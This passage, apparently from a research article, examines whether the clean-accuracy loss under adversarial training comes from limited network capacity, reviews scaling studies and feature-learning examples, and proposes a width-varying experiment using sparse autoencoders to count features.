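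Other scaling studies measure something different. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success by 13.4% on average, against 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. But the models also differed in how they were trained, and the tests used masks, image corruptions and style changes instead of worst-case perturbations. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies adversarial training of text classifiers of different sizes, measuring the computation needed to bring an attack's success rate down to 10% while clean accuracy stays within 2 points of its starting value. Because this design limits the loss of clean accuracy in advance, it cannot show how that loss depends on model size.

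### Why a loss of features is not enough

Even if robust classifiers store fewer features than ordinary ones, they may not have run out of capacity. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier can use any number of features, but it ignores all the weak ones because an attacker can reverse them.

A network may also fail to learn a useful feature because of the order of training. Zhou and Pei argued that a second useful feature is easy to attack when the network has only just learned it. In their numerical example, 60% of images contain both features and 20% contain only the second. The error is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the right class. Learning the second feature would remove the errors on that 20% when the images are clean, but adversarial training would not favor learning it because the average error under attack would rise by about 0.15.

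If the new feature were as hard to attack as the old one, the same formula would give a fall of about 0.12, and learning the new feature would be worthwhile. The obstacle is that the new feature is temporarily easier to attack. The calculation does not involve the network's width, and in principle the network could keep both features once it had made them robust.

In both examples, adversarial training leaves the network with fewer features and lower clean accuracy, as the capacity explanation predicts. So the two changes can occur together even when lost capacity is not the cause.

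### A direct test

A direct test would compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one at each of several widths, keeping the architecture, images and attack the same. It would measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the number of features in every network. The sparse autoencoders used to estimate the number of features should use standardised activations from clean images, since changes in scale and attacked inputs can both alter the count.

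Clean accuracy also depends on how much weight training gives to clean images, so training one robust network at each width would not be enough to test the capacity explanation. Experimenters could vary α, the clean loss's share of the training loss, and compare networks of different widths at the same robust accuracy. If lost capacity explains the lost clean accuracy, the robust network's clean errors should approach the ordinary network's as width grows, and the difference in features should shrink at the same time.

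To find out why features disappear, experimenters would also have to identify the features that the ordinary network has and the robust network lacks. They could then measure how much each one helps on clean images and how far the attack can move it. Features lost for lack of capacity should return in wider networks, while features that the attacker can reverse should stay missing at every width. If the loss of clean accuracy also persists at every width, lost capacity is not its cause. Repeating the experiment at one width with more images would then show how much of the remaining loss comes from limited data.
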